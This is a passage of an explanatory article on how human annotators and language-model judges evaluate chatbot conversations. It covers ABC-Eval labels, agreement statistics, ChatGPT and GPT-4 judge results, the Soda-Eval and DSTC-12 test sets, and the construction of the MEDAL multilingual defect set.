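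Annotators then labelled every chatbot reply for 16 behaviours, which the researchers divided into eight separate tasks.

| Task | The annotator marks a reply that |
|---|---|
| Clarity | is hard to understand |
| Antisocial behaviour | is insulting, hateful or excessively vulgar |
| Talk about itself | states the chatbot's preferences; describes its life |
| Empathy | reacts appropriately to someone's emotions; misunderstands them or reacts inappropriately |
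| Common sense | misunderstands or contradicts common knowledge |
| Facts | uses a fact correctly; gets a fact wrong |
| Consistency | contradicts the chatbot; contradicts or misremembers the user; repeats something needlessly |
| Relevance | ignores the user; brings in unrelated material; follows up the last message; changes the topic |

Ten of ABC-Eval's 16 labels mark defects. The other six mark good or neutral behaviours, such as following up on what the user said. Empathy has two labels, so a reply can receive neither when the conversation doesn't call for an emotional reaction.

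For comparison, annotators also evaluated the conversations using three more familiar methods. They rated whole conversations and individual replies from 1 to 5, and chose the better of two conversations. Each method covered eight qualities, including relevance, consistency and emotional understanding.

### Training and screening the annotators

In the first pilot, annotators did three long tasks with four to nine labels each. They complained of having too much to keep in mind, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.18. For the second pilot, the researchers split the work into tasks of one to four labels, and alpha rose to 0.49. The second pilot had a higher share of graduate-level annotators, but alpha also rose among graduates alone, from 0.39 to 0.50. These pilots covered only a handful of conversations, so the figures are rough.

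To train annotators for each task, the researchers edited three conversations to include the cases people had tended to get wrong in the pilots. A trainee labelled one conversation, saw every disagreement with the official answers along with an explanation, and moved on to the next. The third conversation served as the exam. Anyone who made mistakes on three or more replies could not work on the task. For clarity and antisocial behaviour, the threshold was two.

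Students showed little interest in the work, and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a general crowdsourcing site, had low pass rates. The full study therefore used SurgeHQ, a labelling company, which supplied 125 people who had good records on earlier projects. They earned about $20 an hour, twice the rate for the other groups. It is unclear how much the exam itself improved the labels. In the one pilot that tested this, alpha was 0.43 among all annotators and 0.45 among those who passed.

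### Agreement compared with ordinary ratings

A second annotator labelled about a quarter of the conversations. Annotators agreed more on most of the yes-or-no labels than on most of the ratings and comparisons. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports how well SurgeHQ workers agreed when rating whole conversations. Alpha ranged from 0.13 for grammar to 0.41 for informativeness, with 0.26 for emotional understanding and 0.30 for relevance.

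For yes-or-no labels from two annotators, alpha is almost exactly F1+ plus F1- minus 1. The human scores in the ChatGPT test from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) therefore imply an alpha of 0.44 for both lack of empathy and common sense, and 0.46 for irrelevance. Across the nine behaviours in that test, alpha ranges from 0.41 to 0.65, and annotators agree most on wrong facts.

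This is a clear improvement, but 0.44 still means the annotators often disagreed. On average, each annotator marked 231 of 1,634 replies as lacking empathy, but only about 119 replies were marked by both.

The low agreement on ratings also had causes other than the rating scale. When three chatbot developers rated some of the same conversations, their alpha was 0.59 for emotional understanding and 0.61 for overall quality. Only 25 conversations had two developers' ratings, so these figures are uncertain, but people with similar experience can evidently use a vague scale in similar ways. The detailed labels brought crowdworkers part of the way to this level of agreement.

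### Testing whether the labels were informative

Agreement alone doesn't make a label worth collecting, since annotators could agree perfectly on something as trivial as the number of commas in a reply. To find out which behaviours mattered, Finch and colleagues used each one to predict the quality rating that students had given their own conversations. The students' ratings were a sensible target because the annotators who labelled the behaviours didn't also supply the quality scores.

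Behaviours related to empathy, relevance and consistency predicted quality well, and violations of common sense were among the strongest predictors. The labels were generally better predictors than ratings of similar qualities. Labels for correct and incorrect facts predicted quality poorly, but a student making small talk may not notice a false statement, so this result doesn't show that false statements are harmless.

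The researchers also counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each measure could tell apart, using 32 conversations per chatbot and a 5% significance level. The label for lack of empathy separated five pairs. Ratings of emotional understanding separated three when annotators rated whole conversations and one when they rated individual replies. The irrelevance label had no such advantage over ratings of relevance, since it separated two pairs and the ratings separated two or three. Nobody knew how many pairs really differed, so these counts show sensitivity only if the detected differences are real.

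Finally, the researchers combined all the labels in one statistical model of quality and removed them one at a time to measure what each contributed. Irrelevance, lack of empathy and lack of common sense each added information that the other labels didn't. Ratings of whole conversations overlapped much more, perhaps because an annotator who likes a conversation tends to rate everything about it highly. Together, the ABC-Eval labels explained more of the variation in quality than any other method. Part of that lead may be because there were 16 labels and only seven ratings.

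### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

A developer who learns that 15% of replies contradict common sense can look up those replies and see what went wrong, whereas an average rating of 3.4 doesn't show which replies to check. However, the label doesn't record how bad each fault was, so a chatbot that wishes the user a lovely trip when no trip is planned gets the same mark as one that recommends a bread knife for a wet keyboard.

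Counting the labels doesn't show how good or bad a conversation was overall. A conversation with one cruel reply to a grieving user can be worse than a chat about films with three clumsy replies, even though the chat about films has the higher defect rate. The statistical tests estimate the average effect of a behaviour, so they are little help in judging a particular conversation. Finch and colleagues recommend keeping the 1-to-5 rating for overall quality and adding the labels to diagnose specific weaknesses. Labelling is also slower, since even a reduced set of labels took a median of 15 minutes per conversation, compared with under 3 minutes for all eight ratings of the whole conversation.

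### ChatGPT as a detector in 2023

That cost was one reason to try a language model. Finch and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, on all 1,634 chatbot replies in the 108 conversations that had two sets of human labels. They chose nine behaviours that the earlier study had found most informative: eight defects and one positive behaviour, showing empathy.

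ChatGPT judged one reply for one behaviour at a time. The prompt contained the conversation so far, a question, the reply and a definition of the behaviour. ChatGPT had to give its reasoning and then answer yes or no. For lack of empathy, the question was whether the user would feel that the chatbot had not understood their feelings. The definition for common sense was based on whether a vast majority of people would agree that the reply makes no sense.

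The researchers chose this format by trial and error on the conversations used to train annotators. The annotators' instructions worked poorly for ChatGPT, so the team rewrote them. Adding the annotators' examples made ChatGPT's labels worse, and when it labelled a whole conversation in one pass, it often skipped some of the replies. Because ChatGPT and the annotators worked from different instructions, some of their disagreement may come from the wording.

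For six of the nine behaviours, the researchers also ran specialized classifiers, which are smaller models trained for a single task. One of them, EPITOME, was trained on Reddit posts to recognize empathy. The researchers scored every system against each annotator separately and averaged the two results. The human baseline is one annotator's score against the other, so models and people were both compared with a single annotator at a time.

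| Behaviour | ChatGPT precision | ChatGPT recall | ChatGPT F1+ | Classifier F1+ | Human F1+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of empathy | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Contradicts common sense | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.35 | none | 0.56 |
| Irrelevant | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Ignores the user | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Wrong fact | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
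| Contradicts the user | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.19 | none | 0.49 |
| Repeats itself | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 | none | 0.59 |
| Empathetic | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

ChatGPT fell short of the human score on every behaviour, flagging some too often and others too rarely. It flagged 396 replies for lack of empathy, compared with the annotators' average of 231, and about four in five of its flags were wrong. It also judged twice as many replies irrelevant as people did. It was too lenient on common sense, flagging 219 replies where people flagged 333, and it missed 71% of the violations.

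ChatGPT's accuracy was 72% for lack of empathy, 78% for common sense and 71% for irrelevance. A judge that flagged nothing would have done better on all three, with about 86%, 80% and 84% respectively. For lack of empathy, the published scores imply an average alpha of 0.09 between ChatGPT and the annotators, compared with 0.44 between the annotators themselves.

The researchers were still encouraged, because a general-purpose model with no training for the task had matched or beaten most of the specialized classifiers. But the classifiers were weak baselines. EPITOME, for example, scored 0.54 for empathetic replies, but it marked 1,343 of the 1,634 replies as empathetic, and marking all of them would have scored about 0.55.

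Labelling one behaviour in one conversation cost 2 cents with ChatGPT and between 29 cents and $1.96 with human annotators. But at the precision in the table, a team that wanted reliable empathy labels would have had to pay people to check ChatGPT's flags, and would still have missed nearly two thirds of the defects.

### The errors in ChatGPT's reasoning

For each behaviour, the researchers took 40 replies on which ChatGPT and the annotators disagreed and read ChatGPT's reasoning. They sorted the mistakes into 17 types. The most common, at 23%, was a poor grasp of ordinary human experience. In one example, a user says they have no trip planned but might go somewhere soon, and the chatbot tells them to have a wonderful trip. ChatGPT accepted the reply as polite and friendly.

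Many of ChatGPT's other errors came from losing track of the conversation. It forgot something said earlier in 14% of cases, overlooked part of a reply in 9% and mixed up the order of events in 8%. In one conversation, the user abruptly asks the chatbot for its favourite colour and it answers blue. ChatGPT called the answer completely off topic, explaining that the user had never mentioned colours.

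ChatGPT also stretched the definitions too far in another 14% of cases. When a chatbot called a student's dormitory the largest in Chicago, ChatGPT counted this as a violation of common sense, although few people know how big Chicago's dormitories are. More rarely, it treated a list of alternatives as a list of requirements. One definition required only one sign of empathy, such as understanding. But when a chatbot told a user tired of homework, "I understand, it can definitely be stressful," ChatGPT judged that it had offered no reassurance or support.

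This analysis has two weaknesses. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer, and in 2% of cases the reasoning contradicted the decision. The researchers also treated the disagreements as ChatGPT's mistakes, which is debatable in some cases. In one, a chatbot answered a user's "Hi!" by asking whether they were dating anyone. ChatGPT called this irrelevant and abrupt, which the researchers attributed to a misunderstanding of how conversations begin. Many people would agree with ChatGPT, and the prompt it was given described irrelevant replies as abrupt.

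### Later models and later chatbots

Ebubechukwu, Takeuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue You Can Trust*, repeated the test with GPT-4o, using the same conversations and prompts but leaving out both empathy labels. They report that GPT-4o's overall accuracy was comparable to people's and significantly higher than GPT-3.5's. It scored higher than the human annotators on irrelevance and common sense.

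The scoring rule makes this much less impressive. Where the two annotators disagreed, Ebubechukwu and colleagues counted GPT-4o as correct whichever answer it gave. A judge that never flagged anything would be wrong only on replies that both annotators had flagged. For irrelevance, there were about 142 of these, so the judge would have an accuracy of 91%, compared with 85% for the annotators. GPT-4o may well have been a much better detector than its predecessor, but they don't report the precision and recall needed to show it.

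*Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) used ABC-Eval data for a different task, naming the type of error in a reply. Across three versions of the test, GPT-4o was right in 28% to 47% of cases for the error types the paper treated as known, compared with 11% to 13% for random guessing. Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, did little better than guessing. These figures can't be compared with the detection scores from 2023, because a model can be good at spotting that something is wrong and still choose the wrong name for it.

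The chatbots have changed as much as the judges. Finch and colleagues found violations of common sense in 15% to 20% of replies, irrelevant material in 10% to 20% and a lack of empathy in 5% to 15%. All three defects appear to be much rarer in the conversations behind MEDAL, which reuses some of these labels. That alone would lower a judge's precision. If ChatGPT kept its 2023 recall and false-alarm rate for lack of empathy but only 2% of replies had the defect, about 3% of its flags would be correct.

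The definitions remain more useful than the scores, but some of them fit a style of chatbot that is now less common. The chatbots of 2021 talked as if they were people. One says that its mother is a teacher, and another says that it always wanted an older sister. ABC-Eval treats such a remark as information about the chatbot's life, which becomes a defect if the chatbot later contradicts it. Annotators judging a present-day assistant might label the first mention of a mother as false.

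## Soda-Eval and DSTC-12: test sets built to replace outdated ones

Researchers who test LLM judges usually reuse conversations that people have already rated, and by 2024 most of those came from chatbots that were long out of date. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* surveys these test sets and argues that weak chatbots make the test easy. When many replies are ungrammatical or off topic, a judge can match human ratings fairly well by noticing only those faults, even if it misses every contradiction.

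### The older test sets

Two of the sets date from 2020. For the first, *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) collected 660 replies to 120 unfinished conversations. Dialogue researchers rated each reply for six qualities, such as whether it was understandable and whether it fitted the conversation. People wrote 240 of the replies, and small neural networks produced the rest. In one half of the set, the researchers understood only about half of the network's replies, but 99% of those that people had newly written for the test. A judge that could only tell whether a reply was understandable would therefore do quite well on that half.

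The second set, FED, comes from *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020). Crowdworkers rated 124 conversations for eighteen qualities. Google's chatbot Meena took part in 40 of them, the older chatbot Mitsuku in 44, and the other 40 were between two people. Fluency ratings were already too close to tell the three apart, averaging 2.90 out of 3 for Meena, 2.83 for Mitsuku and 2.80 for people. Overall ratings of whole conversations differed much more, at 4.1 out of 5 for Meena, 3.1 for Mitsuku and 4.6 for people. A judge's scores could therefore correlate fairly well with the overall ratings if the judge only recognized which of the three was talking.

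Two more sets come from the Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of open competitions. The tenth edition's set, described in *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021), contains replies from eight models, ranging from early neural networks to GPT-3, along with human replies and randomly chosen sentences. Annotators rated qualities such as grammar and relevance. The best team's average correlation with human ratings was 0.30. Another team, which had led on the practice data with 0.52, scored 0.02 on the hidden test, so success on one set of old conversations did little to predict success on the next.

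The eleventh edition included ChatGPT. Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* that the winning team combined GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, with smaller trained models. In the multilingual task, its correlation averaged 0.49 for single replies and 0.69 for whole conversations. The 0.69 average overstates its performance because it gives equal weight to the Spanish score of 0.81, which is based on only three conversations. The English score was 0.53.

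*xDial-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) combined 18 older English test sets and machine-translated them into nine languages. It kept the English ratings, which assumes that a reply is as good in Korean as it was in English. That is plausible for relevance but less so for tone, since a translation can be too formal or too familiar. The study tested only the relevance of replies and the coherence of conversations. For relevance, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT reached an average correlation of 0.42 with the human ratings, with 0.47 in English and 0.35 in Hindi. Bilingual speakers also gave the Hindi translations the lowest marks, so part of that gap may come from the translations rather than the judge.

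### Where judges failed on newer conversations

The 2024 survey used SODA, a collection of 1.5 million short English dialogues, to test how well judges evaluated better writing. GPT-3.5 wrote both speakers' lines in one pass, so these are imagined conversations between two characters. Three annotators read 100 of them, marked whether each was fluent, coherent and free of common-sense errors, and rated its overall quality from 1 to 5.

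No annotator found a fluency fault, but a majority judged 12 dialogues incoherent. In one of these, a speaker plans to move back to their home country to be near their family, then reassures their partner that the two of them won't be in different countries. The human rating was 2, while GPT-4 marked the dialogue as coherent and sensible and gave it a 5.

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3 in spring 2024, giving each judge the annotators' own guidelines. The two OpenAI models did as follows on coherence:

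| Judge | Dialogues flagged | Correct flags | Incoherent dialogues missed | Correlation with people | F1+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo has a higher correlation than GPT-4 because it raised no false alarms, but it found only one of the twelve faults. GPT-4 scores higher on F1+, which is calculated here from the counts. Llama 3 70B shared the top correlation for coherence, 0.27, the same value a single correct flag would produce. There are too few incoherent dialogues for the differences between judges to mean much, but missing 10 or 11 out of 12 is a poor result for any of them.

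GPT-4 did better on common sense than on coherence. Its correlation was 0.34 when it was given the annotators' guidelines and 0.43 when it was used with G-Eval, a method that averages 20 answers from the model. Both Llama 3 models scored 0.02. The researchers suggest that a judge can often spot a common-sense error in a single statement, but usually has to compare two statements several lines apart to spot incoherence.

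Some of GPT-4's false alarms relied on specialized knowledge. In one dialogue, a character wants to patent a catalytic converter that they have invented, and GPT-4 flagged this because catalytic converters already exist. The annotators had not flagged it, and the researchers count GPT-4's objection as an error because the history of car parts isn't common knowledge. A reader who wanted the dialogue to be realistic might agree with the objection.

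The best correlation for overall quality was 0.38, achieved by a method called LLM-Eval, which had reached 0.71 on FED's conversations. Judges look worse on the newer dialogues, but some of the drop is expected because those dialogues vary less in quality.

The human labels are also less reliable than they appear. The researchers report agreement of 0.70 for coherence and 0.65 for common sense, measured as the correlation between each annotator's labels and the annotators' average. If that average includes the annotator's own label, as the description implies, three people labelling at random would score between 0.5 and 0.6. Two of the three annotators also co-wrote the paper. Some of the judges' apparent misses may therefore be cases that other careful readers would dispute, though the contradiction about the home country is clear.

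### How GPT-4 labelled Soda-Eval

A hundred dialogues are too few to rank or train judges, so the same three researchers built *Soda-Eval*, published later in 2024. They had GPT-4 label 122,648 replies from 10,000 SODA dialogues, and chose the longest dialogues because they expected these to contain more contradictions.

The researchers first studied 100 dialogues by hand to decide which defects to include. They found no fault in 71% of replies, incoherence in 14%, common-sense errors in 12% and repetition in 8%. Almost none were irrelevant. They put relevance problems at 48% for the older chatbots labelled with ABC-Eval, but that figure includes every change of topic, which ABC-Eval does not treat as a defect, so the real improvement is smaller than it appears.

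GPT-4 then assessed one reply at a time, with the earlier lines as context. The prompt contained definitions of the defects and two worked examples. GPT-4 had to list each defect with a short explanation before rating the reply from 1 to 5. Each reply cost about a cent to assess, compared with an estimated 30 cents for a human annotator.

In one dialogue, a character politely asks to borrow a baseball. The owner refuses and scolds them for taking things without asking. GPT-4 marked the reply as incoherent because the first character had just asked. Both lines sound natural, so a reader skimming them could easily miss the fault.

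GPT-4 found nothing wrong with 74.6% of the replies and gave 81% the top rating. The most common defects were incoherence, at 6.9%, and poor engagement, at 6.5%. Poor engagement is the category closest to missing empathy, because it covers replies that lack a behaviour or an emotion the situation calls for. But most of the replies GPT-4 put in this category were just unhelpful or vague, such as "ok" or "sure", so Soda-Eval is a weak test of whether a judge can recognize coldness.

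A few labels reflect how SODA was made. Its creators had randomly replaced characters' names to make them more diverse without changing the pronouns, and GPT-4 repeatedly flagged the mismatches. The researchers put these reports in a separate category so that users could filter them out.

### What people checked

Ten volunteers from the researchers' laboratory checked samples of GPT-4's work. In one exercise, five of them rated the overall quality of 100 replies from 1 to 5 without seeing GPT-4's assessment. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with their combined ratings. Agreement among the annotators, measured in the same way as in the earlier experiment, was 0.75, so GPT-4 agreed with the group about as closely as an individual annotator did.

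The annotators next saw the faults GPT-4 had listed and could change their ratings. Agreement among them rose to 0.86, and GPT-4's correlation with their ratings rose to 0.82. Most changes lowered the rating. The researchers think the lists helped people notice faults they had missed, especially contradictions, which take effort to find. But people also tend to defer to a confident suggestion, and the experiment can't separate the two effects, so the first set of ratings is the better test of GPT-4.

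The other exercise covered the defects themselves. Three annotators looked at each of 200 replies together with GPT-4's labels and said whether the labels were correct. On average, they accepted 86%. The share that a majority accepted varied with the label:

| GPT-4's label | Replies in the sample | Accepted by a majority |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 61 | 92% |
| Incoherence | 43 | 77% |
| Lack of common sense | 16 | 73% |
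| Repetition | 18 | 61% |

Human annotators rejected about a quarter of GPT-4's labels for the two defects that the test set was meant to emphasize. The true share of wrong labels may be higher, because the annotators could see GPT-4's answer and only had to approve it. They also disagreed with one another fairly often. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.36, although kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same.

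The result for repetition may have a simpler cause. The guidelines printed in the paper wrongly define repetition as inferring information that the dialogue doesn't contain. If the annotators worked from that version, some may have rejected correct labels.

Annotators didn't really test engagement, the category that includes missing empathy. The guidelines told them to check only the objective defects, which didn't include engagement, so it has no acceptance rate.

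The sample is weaker evidence about faults that GPT-4 missed. A majority disagreed with GPT-4 on 5 of the 61 replies it had passed. If the same proportion held throughout Soda-Eval, about 6% of all replies would contain an overlooked fault, nearly as many as GPT-4 marked as incoherent. Five replies are too few for a reliable estimate, but the same version of GPT-4 had also missed 10 of 12 incoherent dialogues from the same collection. It may have been more thorough with Soda-Eval, where it looked at one reply at a time and listed the faults first, but it is unclear how much this helped.

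### Scoring judges against another model's labels

The researchers used Soda-Eval to train and test small judges. They fine-tuned several open models on about 86,000 replies, adjusting the models' weights until their ratings and explanations resembled GPT-4's, and set aside another 12,237 replies for testing.

Before this training, the judges' ratings agreed poorly with GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with GPT-4, and the best small models did about the same. After training, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini reached 0.59. Its explanations also improved. The share of faulty replies in which it identified every fault rose from 62% to 77% with engagement excluded, and from 27% to 49% with engagement included. The judges were usually right when they reported a fault, but all of them overlooked many cases of incoherence, poor common sense and poor engagement.

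These scores are circular because they measure how closely a judge imitates GPT-4. A judge loses marks for finding a contradiction that GPT-4 overlooked and gains them for repeating a fault that GPT-4 invented. Training on GPT-4's labels makes this worse, since a model can raise its score by learning GPT-4's biases as well as its skills. The researchers note that GPT-4 sometimes marked replies as unengaging when people would find them acceptable.

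They also tested the fine-tuned judges on human-rated replies from FED and DSTC-10. These results best indicate what the models had learned. The table shows Spearman correlations before and after training.

| Judge | Soda-Eval (GPT-4's ratings) | FED (human ratings) | DSTC-10 (human ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 → 0.59 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.33 → 0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.31 → 0.35 |
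| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.23 → 0.49 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.21 → 0.27 |

The gains were between 0.22 and 0.30 when measured against GPT-4's ratings but never exceeded 0.07 against human ratings, and Llama 3 8B got worse on FED. This suggests that much of the improvement was specific to GPT-4's way of rating. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the human ratings belong to the outdated sets that Soda-Eval was supposed to replace. A judge that had become better at finding contradictions might gain little on conversations where the main problem is nonsense. Settling the question would take human ratings of a large sample of the newer dialogues, an expense GPT-4 was meant to avoid.

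Other researchers have accepted the same compromise. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a code-quality benchmark in which people scored 15 of 54 directories. The team then adjusted a model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human scores on average, and used it to score the other 39. The paper acknowledges that most of the benchmark measures agreement with a model, and that the alternative was no benchmark. At least the human scores came first and shaped the model's labels, whereas Soda-Eval's human checks came after GPT-4 had finished.

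In those checks, GPT-4's overall ratings were close to people's, so Soda-Eval can probably identify judges that are much worse than GPT-4 was in early 2024. It is much less suitable for measuring how well a judge detects a particular defect, because people rejected many of GPT-4's labels. It also can't show that a judge is better than that version of GPT-4, because a more capable model could get a lower score if it noticed problems that GPT-4 missed.

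### DSTC-12: predicting how students rated their own conversations

The twelfth DSTC, held in 2025, went back to human ratings and used much newer chatbots. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which teams had to predict ratings of whole conversations for ten qualities. Undergraduates had talked to a chatbot for about 15 turns and then filled in a survey about it. Some asked for help with late homework or finding an apartment, and others talked about something bothering them.

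The organizers provided 185 conversations from 2023 and early 2024 for development. The test set had 120 conversations from late 2024 with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and three open models. The organizers allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, to encourage entries that did more than prompt the largest commercial models. Their baseline used a single prompt to get a score from 1 to 5 on each quality from Llama 3 8B.

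Only two teams entered this task, and neither beat the baseline. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting*, tried both prompting and smaller trained models. The trained models did well for some qualities on the development data, but their prompting system came second in the final test, with correlations they call modest. The third-placed system was Qwen2.5-7B with a prompt that explained what each score meant.

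| Quality | Baseline | Elizabeth and colleagues | Other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Trust | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Skill | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Talent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Capability | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Absence of repetition | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
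| Overall | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Official average, ignoring minus signs | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Average with minus signs | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Skill had the lowest average correlation, and it was the only quality where all three systems tended to give higher scores to conversations that students had rated lower. Empathy and proactivity also averaged slightly below zero. The baseline's worst result was for trust, and the third-placed team's was for empathy. Only ten of the thirty correlations are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.18 in either direction with 120 conversations. The organizers, however, describe most of the correlations as significant. None of the ten is for empathy, talent, capability or proactivity.

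The official ranking ignores minus signs in case a team accidentally reversed a scale, so a system that rated skilful chatbots as unskilful earned credit for it. Keeping the signs leaves the baseline first but swaps the order of the two teams.

All the systems preferred the conversations with Mistral's model, which the students ranked significantly lower. The organizers think this is probably why correlations fell so much between the development data and the test.

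The low scores for empathy are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem. The survey asked students whether their conversational partner had "genuine empathy", whereas the baseline's prompt asked whether the chatbot showed understanding and compassion. A student who thinks software can't feel anything could answer no to the survey question even after a kind and attentive conversation. Skill and talent have a similar problem, because the prompt defined them in almost the same words and the survey didn't define them at all.

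The test conversations also came from only six students, an average of 20 each. If some rated more generously than others, a judge could not identify from the transcripts whose rating it had to predict. Mendonça and colleagues report no second set of ratings, so there is no human baseline. However, the students knew how the chatbot had made them feel, which an annotator reading the transcript later can only guess.

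The competition therefore shows that three systems built on small open models, none newer than early 2025, could not predict these students' impressions of empathy. It does not show whether the systems could have recognized a cold reply. Testing that requires labels for the defect itself, which some of the same researchers collected for MEDAL.

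## MEDAL: how a six-language test set of chatbot defects was built

When chatbots write fluently, finding a few cold or foolish replies means reading many good conversations. Mendonça and colleagues had language models do most of the searching for MEDAL, published in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Models wrote 38,400 conversations, and another model labelled them for defects. People then labelled 600 of these conversations, and only the human labels serve as the correct answers when MEDAL is used to test a judge.

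### One model plays the user, another checks it

Each conversation started from a few lines of context. For the keyboard conversation, the context was a scene (someone drops something and feels annoyed), a persona (a Python developer with no experience of Java), a gender and a language. Gemma 3 27B used these to write a message about coffee on a keyboard.

The scenes come from Atomic10x, a machine-generated collection of everyday events and their consequences. The personas come from Persona Hub, a set of character descriptions derived from web pages. If a scene didn't mention a mood, the researchers drew one at random from a balanced list of pleasant and unpleasant moods. In early trials without this step, the simulated users were overwhelmingly happy and excited.

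Randomly combining scenes and personas can create problems that few real users would pose. One Chinese conversation pairs a scene about getting a driving licence with the persona of a stressed lawyer who wants a cocktail. The chatbot, Qwen2.5-72B, congratulates the new driver and recommends a bar. GPT-4.1's rating of this conversation differed from the human rating by three points, and the reason given for the lower rating was that the advice could condone drunk driving.

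GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 27B each wrote opening messages for 400 scenes in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, which makes 4,800 openings. Each opening then went to eight open chatbots from 2024:

- Aya Expanse, with 8 and 32 billion parameters
- Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion
- Qwen2.5, with 3, 7 and 72 billion
- Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft

All eight chatbots answered the same openings, so differences between them can't come from the starting topic. They saw the conversation but not the scene or persona behind it. They were instructed to chat casually in one or two sentences and not to steer towards giving information or completing a task. These instructions suit small talk better than practical problems like a wet keyboard, so they may account for some of the thin advice in MEDAL.

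Before a chatbot saw a user message, Gemini 2.0 Flash checked that the message was natural, short, consistent with the conversation, and written like a user rather than an assistant. If the message failed, the user model tried again, given the rejected version and the reason. Every opening message passed within ten attempts. Later messages were allowed five attempts, and about 90% passed. If all five failed, the conversation ended. Checking roughly quadrupled the number of model calls. Conversations could have up to ten messages, counting both sides, and averaged about nine.

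The checker still missed many role swaps, in which the simulated user starts answering like a chatbot. GPT-4.1 later found these in 4.68% of conversations, or about 1,800. Role swaps and other malformed user messages, mainly ones that mixed languages, affected 6.44% of conversations in total. Removing these conversations left 35,927.

### Writing in each language instead of translating

Earlier multilingual test sets, such as xDial-Eval, mostly translated English conversations. Translated conversations keep the English names, places and events, and can't show how well a chatbot writes in the other language. MEDAL instead prompted the user model, in English, to act as someone from a particular country and write in that country's language. In one English conversation, "funk" means the American music of the 1960s, while in a Portuguese one it means funk carioca, a Brazilian genre.

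Mendonça and colleagues compared conversations written directly in each language with conversations translated from English. All were between Gemma 3 27B and Aya Expanse 32B, and GPT-4.1 did the translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more natural and culturally appropriate version of each pair twice, seeing the two in opposite orders, and a version won only if Gemini chose it both times. The directly written conversations did better in most languages, but in Spanish the two kinds were about equal. No human readers took part, so the result may reflect Gemini's preferences.

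Writing each language's set separately makes comparisons between languages harder, because the conversations differ in subject and quality and different people labelled them. A judge that scores lower in Portuguese than in French may be worse at Portuguese, or the Portuguese conversations may have been harder to judge or their annotators stricter.

### GPT-4.1 as a first sieve

GPT-4.1 labelled every remaining conversation for the eight defects taken from ABC-Eval and rated it from 1 to 5. More than 80% of conversations received a 5 in every language except German, where the figure was about 70%, mainly because the Qwen chatbots kept switching to Chinese or English. No conversation received a 1.

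These scores show why the researchers needed a way to pick out conversations likely to contain defects. If GPT-4.1's rates of under 5% for missing empathy, poor common sense and irrelevance are roughly right, a random sample of 100 non-German conversations would contain fewer than five examples of each. The researchers estimated that labelling 100 conversations takes about four hours, so labelling all 35,927 once would take more than 1,400 hours.

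To save money, MEDAL gave GPT-4.1 only a short definition of each defect, without the rules for borderline cases. This made GPT-4.1 more likely to flag doubtful conversations, which is useful in a first pass because people can reject false alarms later but are unlikely to see a defect that GPT-4.1 missed.

The researchers also ran GPT-4.1 five times on the 600 conversations they eventually chose. It labeled each type of defect as 0 if absent and 1 if present. The average standard deviation across runs was 0.02 for unsafe content, 0.04 for missing empathy, 0.09 for poor common sense and 0.10 for incoherence. Some conversations may therefore have been included as examples of poor common sense because of a label that another run would have reversed.

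### Choosing 600 conversations

The researchers wanted 100 conversations per language with a balanced mix of defects, overall scores and chatbots. They dropped conversations with replies in the wrong language, then started with ones that GPT-4.1 had judged free of defects, choosing one for each of the 16 pairings of two user models and eight chatbots.

The researchers then added conversations with different defects, each time preferring one that made the mix of scores and chatbots more even. The stronger chatbots seldom showed the rarer defects, so often no conversation met every condition, and the researchers dropped whichever condition they couldn't meet. As a result, the examples of rarer defects probably come mostly from the weaker chatbots. The method also favours defects that GPT-4.1 can detect.

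### Ten annotators and 9,000 judgements

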